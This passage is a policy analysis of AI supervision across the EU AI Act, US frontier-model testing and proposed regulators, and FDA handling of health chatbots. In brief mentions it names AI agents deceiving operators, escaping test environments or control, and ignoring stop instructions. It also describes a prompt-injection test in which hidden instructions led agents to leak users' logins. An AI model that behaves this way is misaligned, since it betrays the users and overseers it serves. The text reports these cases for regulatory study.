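When one company makes both the model and the application, the European Commission's *Article 75* leaves some applications with national authorities: AI in Annex I products, AI in critical infrastructure, AI for the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. According to Mondaq, the exceptions for sector products and critical infrastructure came from the Council, which represents national governments. National authorities therefore keep the fields where they already had the most specialized supervisors.

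The AI Office received strong powers over the applications it supervises. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, order it to explain how a system works and fine it daily for refusing to cooperate. A national authority that suspects a problem with one of these applications can ask the Office to look into it. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, and a harmful chatbot could keep harming people during that time.

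### Machinery moves to its own law

The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's high-risk rules and into the EU's Machinery Regulation. Without this change, manufacturers of industrial robots would have had to satisfy both laws, as manufacturers of medical devices must still satisfy the AI Act and the medical device rules. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. These requirements must apply by August 2, 2028.

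The amendment that moved machinery to its own sector law was late and contentious, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament had wanted to do this for every product in the same part of Annex I as machinery, but A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that only machinery moved. By August 2027, the Commission will specify which AI requirements it can limit for the other products because their own laws already give equal protection.

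The move mostly affects where the rules are written, because the authority that checks machines would normally have enforced the AI rules for them anyway. Manufacturers get one set of requirements, written for equipment that can crush or cut people. But the rules for different sectors could diverge. If a general-purpose model misreads safety instructions, a robot maker and a medical device maker could end up with different duties to test for the same fault.

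A narrower definition of "safety component" also puts fewer products in the high-risk category. It no longer covers AI that schedules a machine's maintenance for convenience, but it does cover AI that stops a press when someone's hand enters it, and any component whose failure would endanger people.

### One model, three products

Suppose a developer builds a general-purpose model with systemic risk and sells a chatbot based on it. A bank uses the same model to build a credit tool, and a medical company uses it to build a device that reads patients' records and warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. This kind of device needs an outside assessment before it can be sold.

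| Product | Maker | Supervisor under the AI Act | Start of high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | The model's developer | AI Office | None for ordinary use, but users must be told that it is AI |
| Credit tool | A bank | National financial supervisor | December 2, 2027 |
| Medical device | A device company | National medical-device authority | August 2, 2028 |

The AI Office also supervises the model underneath all three. But who supervises an application can depend on who built it. If the model's developer built the credit tool and sold it to the bank, the AI Office would supervise the developer, and the financial supervisor would supervise the bank's use of the tool. If the developer built the medical device, the device authority would still be responsible, because the exception for Annex I products applies no matter who makes them.

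Suppose the model sometimes misses the word "no" in long documents. The chatbot tells a tenant his lease allows pets when it doesn't. The credit tool reads "no missed payments" as "missed payments" and refuses a loan. The device reads "no kidney disease" as "kidney disease" and gives a false warning.

The financial supervisor might learn about the refused loans, and the device authority about the false warnings. Each could order a repair to the product it oversees. The bank could have an employee check every refusal, and the device company could add a second reading of the record. These repairs would protect the bank's applicants and the device company's patients, but neither regulator would necessarily learn that the fault was in the model or that other companies' products had it too.

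The developer is most likely to notice the common cause, since it can compare complaints from its own users with complaints from business customers. The Omnibus makes this more likely by requiring a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk application and the company that supplies its model. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the maker needs to comply with the Act. Inside Privacy notes that breaking this rule can bring a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

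Among public authorities, the AI Office is best placed to see the pattern. It takes complaints from the public about the applications it supervises, and from companies that build products on general-purpose models. A national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk application because it lacks information about the model can ask the Office for help, and the Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. If the financial supervisor and the device authority both asked about the same model, the Office would have a good reason to test it.

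But this depends on both authorities suspecting the model. National authorities must also notify the Commission of serious incidents, which include deaths and serious injuries, but a wrongly refused loan or a false warning would usually not qualify. Articles 74 and 75 do not require national authorities to send the AI Office reports of ordinary faults for comparison. The six regulators in the invented grid had no body to pool their reports. The EU has one in the AI Office, but the office does not routinely receive such reports.

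The AI Office might also have trouble acting on this fault. Missing the word "no" is not one of the code's four risks, so a developer could evaluate its model thoroughly for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control without finding it. The Office could insist that the developer document the weakness for companies that build on the model, but it would have a harder time forcing the developer to fix it unless the fault was serious enough to count as a systemic risk.

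The Office would have much stronger grounds to act if the model instead deleted records after users told it to stop. That is a form of loss of control, a risk that developers who follow the code must already look for. If the problem was serious enough, the Office could require changes to the model itself, which would protect users of all three products. The EU's structure therefore works best for faults that fit a named hazard. An ordinary reliability problem spread thinly across sectors could still go unrecognized.

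### Thirty-six people and eight contact points

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. The code's drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under the strictest rules, which would give the unit about two to seven people per company. Each company may release several models a year, and the staff must also read documents and incident reports.

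A year earlier, the drafters had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. They compared the Office unfavorably with AISI, which had recruited from leading AI companies by approaching people directly, paying well above normal government salaries and hiring quickly. The EU has legal powers that AISI lacks but a much smaller team, and will probably have to rely on companies' own evaluations for most models.

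The Omnibus gave the Office more applications to supervise. Legislators wrote that the Office should have adequate resources, but left the amount to the normal budget process. It can get some help from outside experts and specialists borrowed from national authorities. It will also pass pre-market assessments of the high-risk applications it supervises to independent testing organizations paid by the applicants.

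Limited information is another constraint. After OpenAI models breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

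Member states have been slow too. The same report found that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission who their single point of contact was. A national authority has to go through this contact point when it asks the AI Office to investigate a chatbot. In a country without one, a regulator could still contact the AI Office informally, but it would have no official way to start the four-month period.

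### Ireland and the countries with a lead authority

The Act lets each country appoint one supervisory authority or several. In September 2025 Ireland named 15, including its central bank, its medicines and medical-device regulator, its data protection commission and its workplace relations commission. It also planned a national AI office to coordinate them and act as the contact point.

Spain instead created a specialized AI supervision agency in 2023, before the Act was final. Germany's government proposed to make the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, the lead authority for AI.

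These choices lead to similar results in banking and medical devices, because Article 74 assigns banks' AI to the financial supervisor and medical devices to the device authority in every country, unless a government makes an exception. A country with a lead authority would therefore handle the credit tool and the medical device much as Ireland does. The choice matters more in fields such as hiring and education, for which the Act does not name a supervisor.

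In those fields a lead authority can hire one team of AI specialists and compare complaints from employers with those from schools. Ireland's approach puts regulators who already know employment law in charge of hiring tools, but each authority then needs someone who understands AI. This could be expensive for a country of about five million people, unless the central office supplies the expertise as the hub of a hub-and-spoke design.

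How well Ireland coordinates affects the rest of the EU, because many large American technology companies have their European headquarters there. When a company reports a serious incident with a high-risk application that the AI Office supervises, the Office must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. Article 75 does not require the Office to send it directly to authorities in the other 26 member states. The Irish authorities could often be the first national regulators to learn of an incident, and might need to warn the others.

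### Are banks under double supervision?

Soon after the EU agreed on the original Act, *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks* reported policy insiders' warnings that banks could end up in a "supervisory turf war". The insiders were concerned that the Act would create new regulators for AI, although the European Central Bank (ECB) already examined banks' AI. The ECB does this as part of supervising model risk, the danger that a bank loses money by relying on a faulty calculation.

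The Act removes much of this problem by making the existing financial supervisor responsible for banks' high-risk AI. The Omnibus preserved this arrangement by keeping the financial systems that banks provide out of the AI Office's exclusive jurisdiction. National supervisors of the eurozone banks that the ECB oversees should also send the ECB any findings relevant to its work.

Some duplication remains. The ECB directly supervises the largest eurozone banks, so such a bank might have to explain its credit tool to the ECB under banking law and to a national supervisor under the AI Act. A third authority could oversee its hiring software. Governments may also assign AI Act oversight of banks to a body other than the financial supervisor, as long as that body coordinates with the supervisor.

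I think part of this duplication is worthwhile, for the same reason Australia separated prudential supervision from conduct supervision. The ECB wants to know whether a bank's credit tool could lose it money, while the AI Act also covers whether the tool treats applicants fairly. A tool that wrongly rejects people from one ethnic group might be profitable, so a supervisor interested only in the bank's safety could miss the harm. Making the bank prepare the same evidence twice is wasteful, and the supervisors could avoid this by accepting the same documents and test results.

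### Did the amendments only buy time?

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Omnibus missed its opportunity. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave Brussels more time. She thinks the Act demands too much from makers of high-risk applications, and that they will face most of the same demands when the delay ends.

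The EU's legislators justified the delay by saying that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late and that many countries had not set up their authorities. Without standards, a small company would have to guess what level of accuracy a regulator would accept, and might have to pay to redo the work later. The shortage of contact points in March supports the claim that national governments were not ready.

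Raposo is largely right about the requirements for high-risk applications, and A&O Shearman also concluded that the Omnibus left the Act's core structure in place. But Raposo's description fits the changes in supervision less well, because the AI Office gained exclusive authority over a large class of applications, machinery moved to another law, and model suppliers took on enforceable duties to the companies that build on their models.

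The delay also leaves the Act, for now, much stronger on hazards in frontier models than on the use of AI in each sector. The AI Office can already enforce the rules on frontier models, while the high-risk rules for lending and hiring start 16 months later and those for medical devices two years later. In the meantime, the Act's transparency rules and its bans on practices such as social scoring apply, and sector regulators keep their older powers. A medical-device authority can therefore act against an unsafe device, but it cannot yet use the Act's specific requirements on data quality or human oversight.

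The Commission originally proposed to link the delayed starting date to the readiness of standards and other support. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates. Companies can plan for these, but extending them would require another law. If the standards or the national authorities are late again, the EU will have to choose between enforcing rules that companies don't know how to meet and granting a second delay.

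## The United States: federal testing of frontier models and the 2026 proposals for a regulator

The United States government has tested frontier models since 2024, but no federal law requires developers to take part, so CAISI, the testing center within the standards agency NIST, relies on agreements with them. In 2026 the White House nonetheless used export controls to force two models off the market for 19 days. That same year, members of Congress and a leading AI executive published rival plans for a permanent regulator. Almost all of this activity is organized by hazard.

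### What CAISI tests

CAISI's mandate dates from June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI. He made the center the industry's main contact in government for testing and told it to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. He also asked it to examine foreign models, including for backdoors.

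The center gets access to American models through voluntary agreements. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested one model from each company, covering biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The institute could share its findings with the developer but could not delay a release.

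CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek included a test of "agent hijacking", in which testers gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow the hidden instructions, for example by sending out a user's login details. A bank and a hospital can both use the results of one central test like this, but the damage a hijacked agent could do depends on which of their systems it can reach.

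### The TRAINS taskforce

Most of the government's knowledge about weapons is outside NIST, and much of it is classified. A scientist at a nuclear weapons laboratory can judge whether a model's answer about bomb design is correct, but a computer scientist at NIST usually can't and may not have the clearance to check. In November 2024 the Commerce Department therefore created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, chaired by the institute, whose members would design tests and carry out red-teaming together. The founding members were the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health.

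The founding list included no civilian sector regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration, the bank supervisors or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The National Institutes of Health were on the list, but they fund and carry out medical research and do not approve drugs or devices. CISA was the only part of Homeland Security on the list, which left out the Transportation Security Administration, the department's pipeline regulator.

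This group was well suited to testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but less suited to working out what a finding would mean for a hospital or a payment system. In the Mythos case, for example, it took a central bank to recognize that a rush of software repairs could itself cause outages.

It is unclear whether TRAINS still operates. CAISI would have to convene it, and CAISI had a difficult year in 2026.

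### CAISI stops publishing

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a center with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. The administration has renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, but most people still call it CAISI.

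Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political appointees would soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Britain made a similar move in July by putting AISI in the Cabinet Office, but AISI still publishes many of its results.

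CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Sector regulators can depend heavily on such reports. In the Mythos case, bank supervisors in several countries learned what the model could do largely from AISI's public reports. An American regulator outside the national security agencies now has to rely on CAISI staff to contact it with their findings.

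In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A broader draft bill that Obernolte published earlier that month would have let the Commerce Secretary appoint the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A law would make the center harder to abolish but would do less to protect its independence, since the secretary who chose the director would answer to the president.

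### From voluntary review to export controls

At the start of June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for federal agencies to review frontier models. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued that the order created the basic structure of a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* noted that companies could not tell what they would gain by volunteering.

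On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both. A company that sells access online can't easily check every customer's nationality, so a ban on foreign users can amount to a ban on everyone. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that both companies considered the government's demands excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

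The government had shown that it could restrict a frontier model within days, which neither CAISI nor AISI can do. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system. If a company expects the government to block its model for refusing a review, it will treat the review as compulsory, whatever the order says.

This system lacks most of what makes licensing predictable. As of October the administration had not published the framework, so Conner could not say which models it covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because AISI depends on American developers for many of the models it tests.

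Before the export controls, Heath (2026) warned in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relied on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking and accountability. After the controls, Adam Thierer, a fellow at a libertarian think tank, said that the administration's priority was apparently "taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). Officials may well have had good evidence of a cyber danger, but without a published test or threshold, nobody outside could tell whether the restriction was justified or political, and other developers could not learn what to fix.

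### The September accord and the December deadline

On September 29, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump signed another executive order and announced a voluntary safety accord with leading AI companies. He asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". ABC News reported that by November the administration had not explained how it would check whether they were keeping their promises. A White House task force under Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), now manages relations with the developers.

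Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, a deadline the task force set in early December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The auditors will therefore start work a month before anyone has decided what they should audit. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules. Without comparable rules, AI auditors will probably begin by checking whether a company follows its own safety policy, and a company with a vague policy could pass easily.

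The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complained that safety claims rest on tests by AI companies or by vendors they select. It proposed a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and fund them independently. An auditor whose contract comes up for renewal every year has a reason not to upset the client, and the accord has no obvious provision to remove that incentive.

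### A watchdog modelled on FINRA

The complaints about June also led Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to propose a permanent body on July 14. His Frontier AI Standards Body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organization that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it and must approve most of its rules.

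Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. A board of independent technical experts would review the models, and federal agencies and national laboratories would help design the tests. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the process had proved effective, models would have to pass it before release in the United States.

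The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea. According to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, the White House was reviewing a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. Officials hoped it would satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by the administration's inconsistency. Both industries would help set the safety standards.

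This would give one sector more influence than the others. Banks would have a say in which cyber tests a model must pass, while hospitals and water utilities, which have less money to defend themselves, might not. Choosing the SEC also raises a problem seen in 2008 at AIG, whose group supervisor's main job was protecting savings banks. The SEC exists to protect investors and keep markets orderly, so its staff would understand a threat to the stock exchange much better than a threat from a pathogen.

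FINRA is a sector body, since it oversees one kind of firm. An AI regulator modeled on it would treat frontier development as a sector and divide the testing by hazard. Whether it counted as a sector body or a hazard body would depend on the level being considered, as Simon observed of government bureaus. Its practical advantage would be power over the developer, which American sector regulators mostly lack.

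### Five proposals on one grid

The first of the current congressional bills grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on June 4. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos had moved her to support the draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts that the two introduced the core of the draft on July 23 as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

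Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, one Republican and two Democrats, outlined the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19 and released a draft text on December 2. None of the bills had become law by early December.

The table compares the three bills with Hassabis's plan and with a framework that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published on October 7. The information on the bills comes from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

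| Proposal | Hazards named | Who tests | What can follow | Role of sector agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities | An industry-funded standards body | Eventually, no US release without passing | Federal agencies help design tests |
| Cantwell | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; unsafe self-improvement | Government and outside experts | No release without an independent audit; penalties undecided | Relevant agencies work with NIST on standards |
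| FRONTIER Act | "Catastrophic risk" | Independent verification organizations | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | None described |
| MONITOR Act | Dangers of advanced models in general | Independent verification organizations | No release without approval | None described |
| SAFE AI Act | Threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security; rapid self-improvement | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, blocked releases, civil penalties and liability | None described |

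All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues don't mention a role for bank supervisors, health regulators or other sector agencies in any of them. Those agencies would presumably keep their present powers, because a new law on frontier models does not repeal older laws on lending or medical devices unless it does so explicitly. But a regulator with no duty to inform them could find a fault that affects hospitals and tell only the developer.

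Cantwell's framework comes closest to connecting the two structures. It would have NIST write the standards in coordination with other relevant agencies (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). It also covers children's use of AI, support for workers, and human oversight of AI in consequential decisions. The framework has no legislative text yet, but Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January, which could put Cantwell back in charge of the Commerce Committee.

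Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Broadly, the federal government would have governed how companies build models, and states would have kept more freedom to regulate how people use them. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws, so a state could regulate both.

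### Who should do the testing, and when

The bills differ most on who should test models. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess a developer's models. These bodies can pay higher salaries than the government can, and several could work at once. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators could use classified information about weapons and would have no incentive to please a client.

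The best choice of tester may depend on the hazard. One of Cantwell's committee aides told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that testing a model's ability to design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise. The aide thought a third party might be well qualified to test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This is persuasive because checking whether an agent lied about deleting a file, for example, doesn't require a security clearance.

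Placing government evaluators inside AI companies would require much more money than CAISI has. If the government put five evaluators in each of six companies, at $350,000 per evaluator per year for pay, equipment and travel, the total would be $10.5 million a year. That is slightly more than CAISI's entire budget, and it doesn't include the cost of writing standards or examining foreign models.

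The timing of tests matters as much as who runs them. Hassabis's tests would take place in the last weeks before release, while the SAFE AI Act would also require testing before a company deployed a model internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other civil society groups complained in a September letter to the Senate that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models. A test just before release comes too late for such incidents. Thirty days is also short for a human uplift study, because researchers have to recruit and observe participants.

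The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on automated AI research, a hazard that no sector regulator would be likely to look for. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight, so CAISI could in effect prohibit fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

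The companies have been lobbying too. In October, a draft bill leaked that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

Incident reports could reveal problems that tests miss. In June Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers of covered models seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). This would collect reports from different developers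 in one place. But a hospital that noticed a fault could still report it only to its supplier or its own regulator, and the department would not have to warn other regulators.

### Measuring only what companies and security agencies fear

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy examined the FINRA plan in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026). Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the National Security Agency and Tabassi chief AI adviser at NIST. They thought a FINRA-style body could work but warned that the public would not trust one that "measures only what companies and security agencies fear" and ignores people's concerns about jobs, privacy and inequality.

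The grid supports their description. AI companies already test for all three capabilities Hassabis names, and CAISI's list is about national security. Of the five proposals, only Cantwell's clearly covers work and everyday decisions, in a part of the framework separate from the standards on catastrophic risk.

Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, gave the best reply in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. Writing in early 2025, when some people expected the administration to close the institute, he argued that measuring the risk of biological attacks and large-scale cyberattacks is obviously a job for government. He wrote that the Biden administration had stretched "AI safety" to cover everything from biased algorithms to human extinction, which made an effective policy impossible and turned safety into a partisan subject. He wanted the institute to test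 for catastrophic harms but have no regulatory powers. He noted that most of the other harms that worry policymakers are already unlawful.

This reply works fairly well for privacy, because a regulator or a court can already act when a company misuses someone's data. It works less well for jobs, where existing law offers little help because employers may generally replace workers with software. But a broader testing body would not help much either. A test can show that a model can do an accountant's tasks, but counting the accountants who have lost their jobs takes labor statistics. Someone in government should track the effect on jobs, but it need not be the people who test for bioweapons.

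Ball's reply is weakest on discrimination, which American enforcers, like British ones, have to find case by case. If many employers use the same model to sort job applications, one central test could reveal a bias that each employer would struggle to detect among its own applicants.

Ball described a related problem by imagining a hospital's technology chief choosing an AI system to update patients' records. The state regulator's guidance amounts to telling the hospital to do a good job, and neither the regulator nor the hospital knows what a good job would be. He wanted the institute to publish tools for building tests of particular tasks, so that regulators could write measurable rules. That would be a hub-and-spoke design with the institute as a purely advisory hub. He accepted that no institute could write tests for every use in the economy.

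A reader replied that the institute would do better with a narrower focus, and that existing regulators should commission tests for their own fields, except in industries critical to national security. This division of labor is more realistic for now, because CAISI has $10 million a year and no permanent director and could hardly do more than the narrower role. It depends on sector regulators having the money and skill to commission good tests.

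The Council on Foreign Relations article also proposes separating three functions: defining what counts as safe, building the testing equipment, and evaluating models. AI companies could pay for shared equipment, but none of their money should reach the people who write the definitions. The article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid rating agencies to grade their securities before 2008. Neutral funding would address part of the article's warning, because the public could at least trust that companies had not chosen which cyber or biological dangers to measure, even if the tests still left out jobs and inequality.

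The September letter to the Senate suggests that some consumer advocates accept a narrow start. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen signed it alongside organizations that work mainly on catastrophic risk. The signatories asked for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits of advanced models as a minimum, and described measures such as protections for children who use chatbots as important but additional.

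## General-purpose chatbots used for health and companionship

Many people ask general-purpose chatbots about their symptoms, and some talk to them as they would to a friend. A chatbot can persuade a sick person not to see a doctor, or encourage a lonely teenager's suicidal thoughts. Neither harm appears on CAISI's list of biological, chemical and cyber threats. A health regulator may miss these harms too, because companies mostly don't sell these chatbots as health products.

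### The intended-use test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, which under federal law generally include software whose maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for the agency's advisers, explains that intent means objective intent. The evidence can include what the company says about the product and how the company designed and distributes it.

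A developer that trains a model for many tasks usually does not intend it for a particular medical use, so the model is generally not a medical device. A product that another company builds on the same model can be one. The table applies the paper's examples to four products that could all use the same model.

| Product | What its maker intends | Likely FDA treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Answering questions on any subject | Not a device |
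| Training tool for doctors | Education | Not a device |
| Reminder app for people with a chronic disease | Helping patients keep track of their care | Possibly a device, but FDA may choose not to enforce the rules |
| App that recommends a treatment to a patient | Treating disease | A device that FDA oversees |

This test suits products that do only what their makers designed them to do. FDA's paper gives the example of an app that looks up whether a herb and a drug interact. The agency generally leaves such an app alone because the risk is low. A version with generative AI might also recommend a different drug. The app would then be giving treatment advice even though its maker's intention had not changed.

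The test also gives companies a reason to claim less. A startup that says its chatbot treats depression has to prove it to the FDA, while a company that offers a general chatbot and warns users not to rely on it for treatment may not have to show anything, even if far more depressed people use it.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records and ask about test results, but OpenAI states that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Quincy Martin, a student fellow at the Petrie-Flom Center, and Alex Peile, a Harvard law student, argue in the center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that this disclaimer should not settle whether the product is a medical device. The FDA can also consider how customers use a product, and they think OpenAI's failure to block requests for a diagnosis is evidence that it intends that use.

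The argument is fairly strong for ChatGPT Health, because a company that invites people to upload their medical records has designed something for patients. It is weaker for an ordinary chatbot, because if failing to block medical questions were enough to show intent, search engines would be medical devices too.

### An advisory committee that left out the popular chatbots

FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on November 6, 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. According to the minutes, FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the chair began by excluding broadly available AI tools and limiting the discussion to products intended for mental-health conditions. By then, FDA had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices with AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

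The agency asked about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. Members thought it could shorten waiting times, but worried that it would miss signs of danger or give unsafe advice. They wanted trials to measure how often it missed those signs. They considered it much riskier to sell such a chatbot without a prescription, and riskier still to let it diagnose people by itself. For children and adolescents, they wanted large pediatric trials and continuous oversight by clinicians.

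Several speakers said the public was already using something close to the riskiest version. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and Desmond Ong of the University of Texas presented evidence that general-purpose models can reinforce delusions and respond dangerously to suicidal users. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research nonprofit, said the distinction between wellness tools and mental-health devices was flawed because a user with a mild problem can quickly slip into a crisis.

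A chatbot made for therapy can be much more careful. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College described Therabot, which his team trained on conversations written by experts. In a randomized trial with 210 adults, people with depression who used it for four weeks reported that their symptoms fell by about half on average. Researchers read every message and stepped in when someone seemed at risk. But the comparison group was on a waiting list and received no treatment. The committee wanted stronger comparisons, because almost any regular attention may do better than waiting.

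### FDA's 2026 policy

In January 2026 FDA revised two guidance documents, one on low-risk wellness products and one on software that helps clinicians make decisions. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented them as a way to promote AI. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) noted that neither document specifically mentions AI. They also noted that FDA issued both without asking for public comment, which was unusual for changes of this size.

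Makary said of tools that provide information, such as ChatGPT and Google, "We're not going to outrun that lion," according to MeriTalk. He rightly did not want to shut down a product over one inaccurate answer, but said the agency should guard against major safety concerns. FDA would need a way to tell one mistake from a pattern, however, and a company that does not make medical devices has no duty to send it device reports.

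In August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. It proposes rating risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and by how serious the consequences of an error could be. The paper does not resolve which products count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy. MedTech Dive reported afterwards that no device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way.

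FDA's approach would make the device manufacturer evaluate the finished device, not the general-purpose model it uses. The model's developer could voluntarily file information about the model with FDA and permit manufacturers to refer to it. In the EU, by contrast, model suppliers must give makers of high-risk applications the information they need. An American manufacturer may find out only from its own tests that a developer's update to the model has changed how the device behaves.

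More than 500 comments came in, and RAPS's *GenAI* described their advice as conflicting. Groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted tech companies to be responsible for safety, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

### Utah's step-by-step approval of AI prescribing

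Utah shows how much easier it is to check a narrow use. On October 5, 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a state-approved pilot in which its AI writes first prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported, physicians reduce their checks in three stages:

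1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient gets it.
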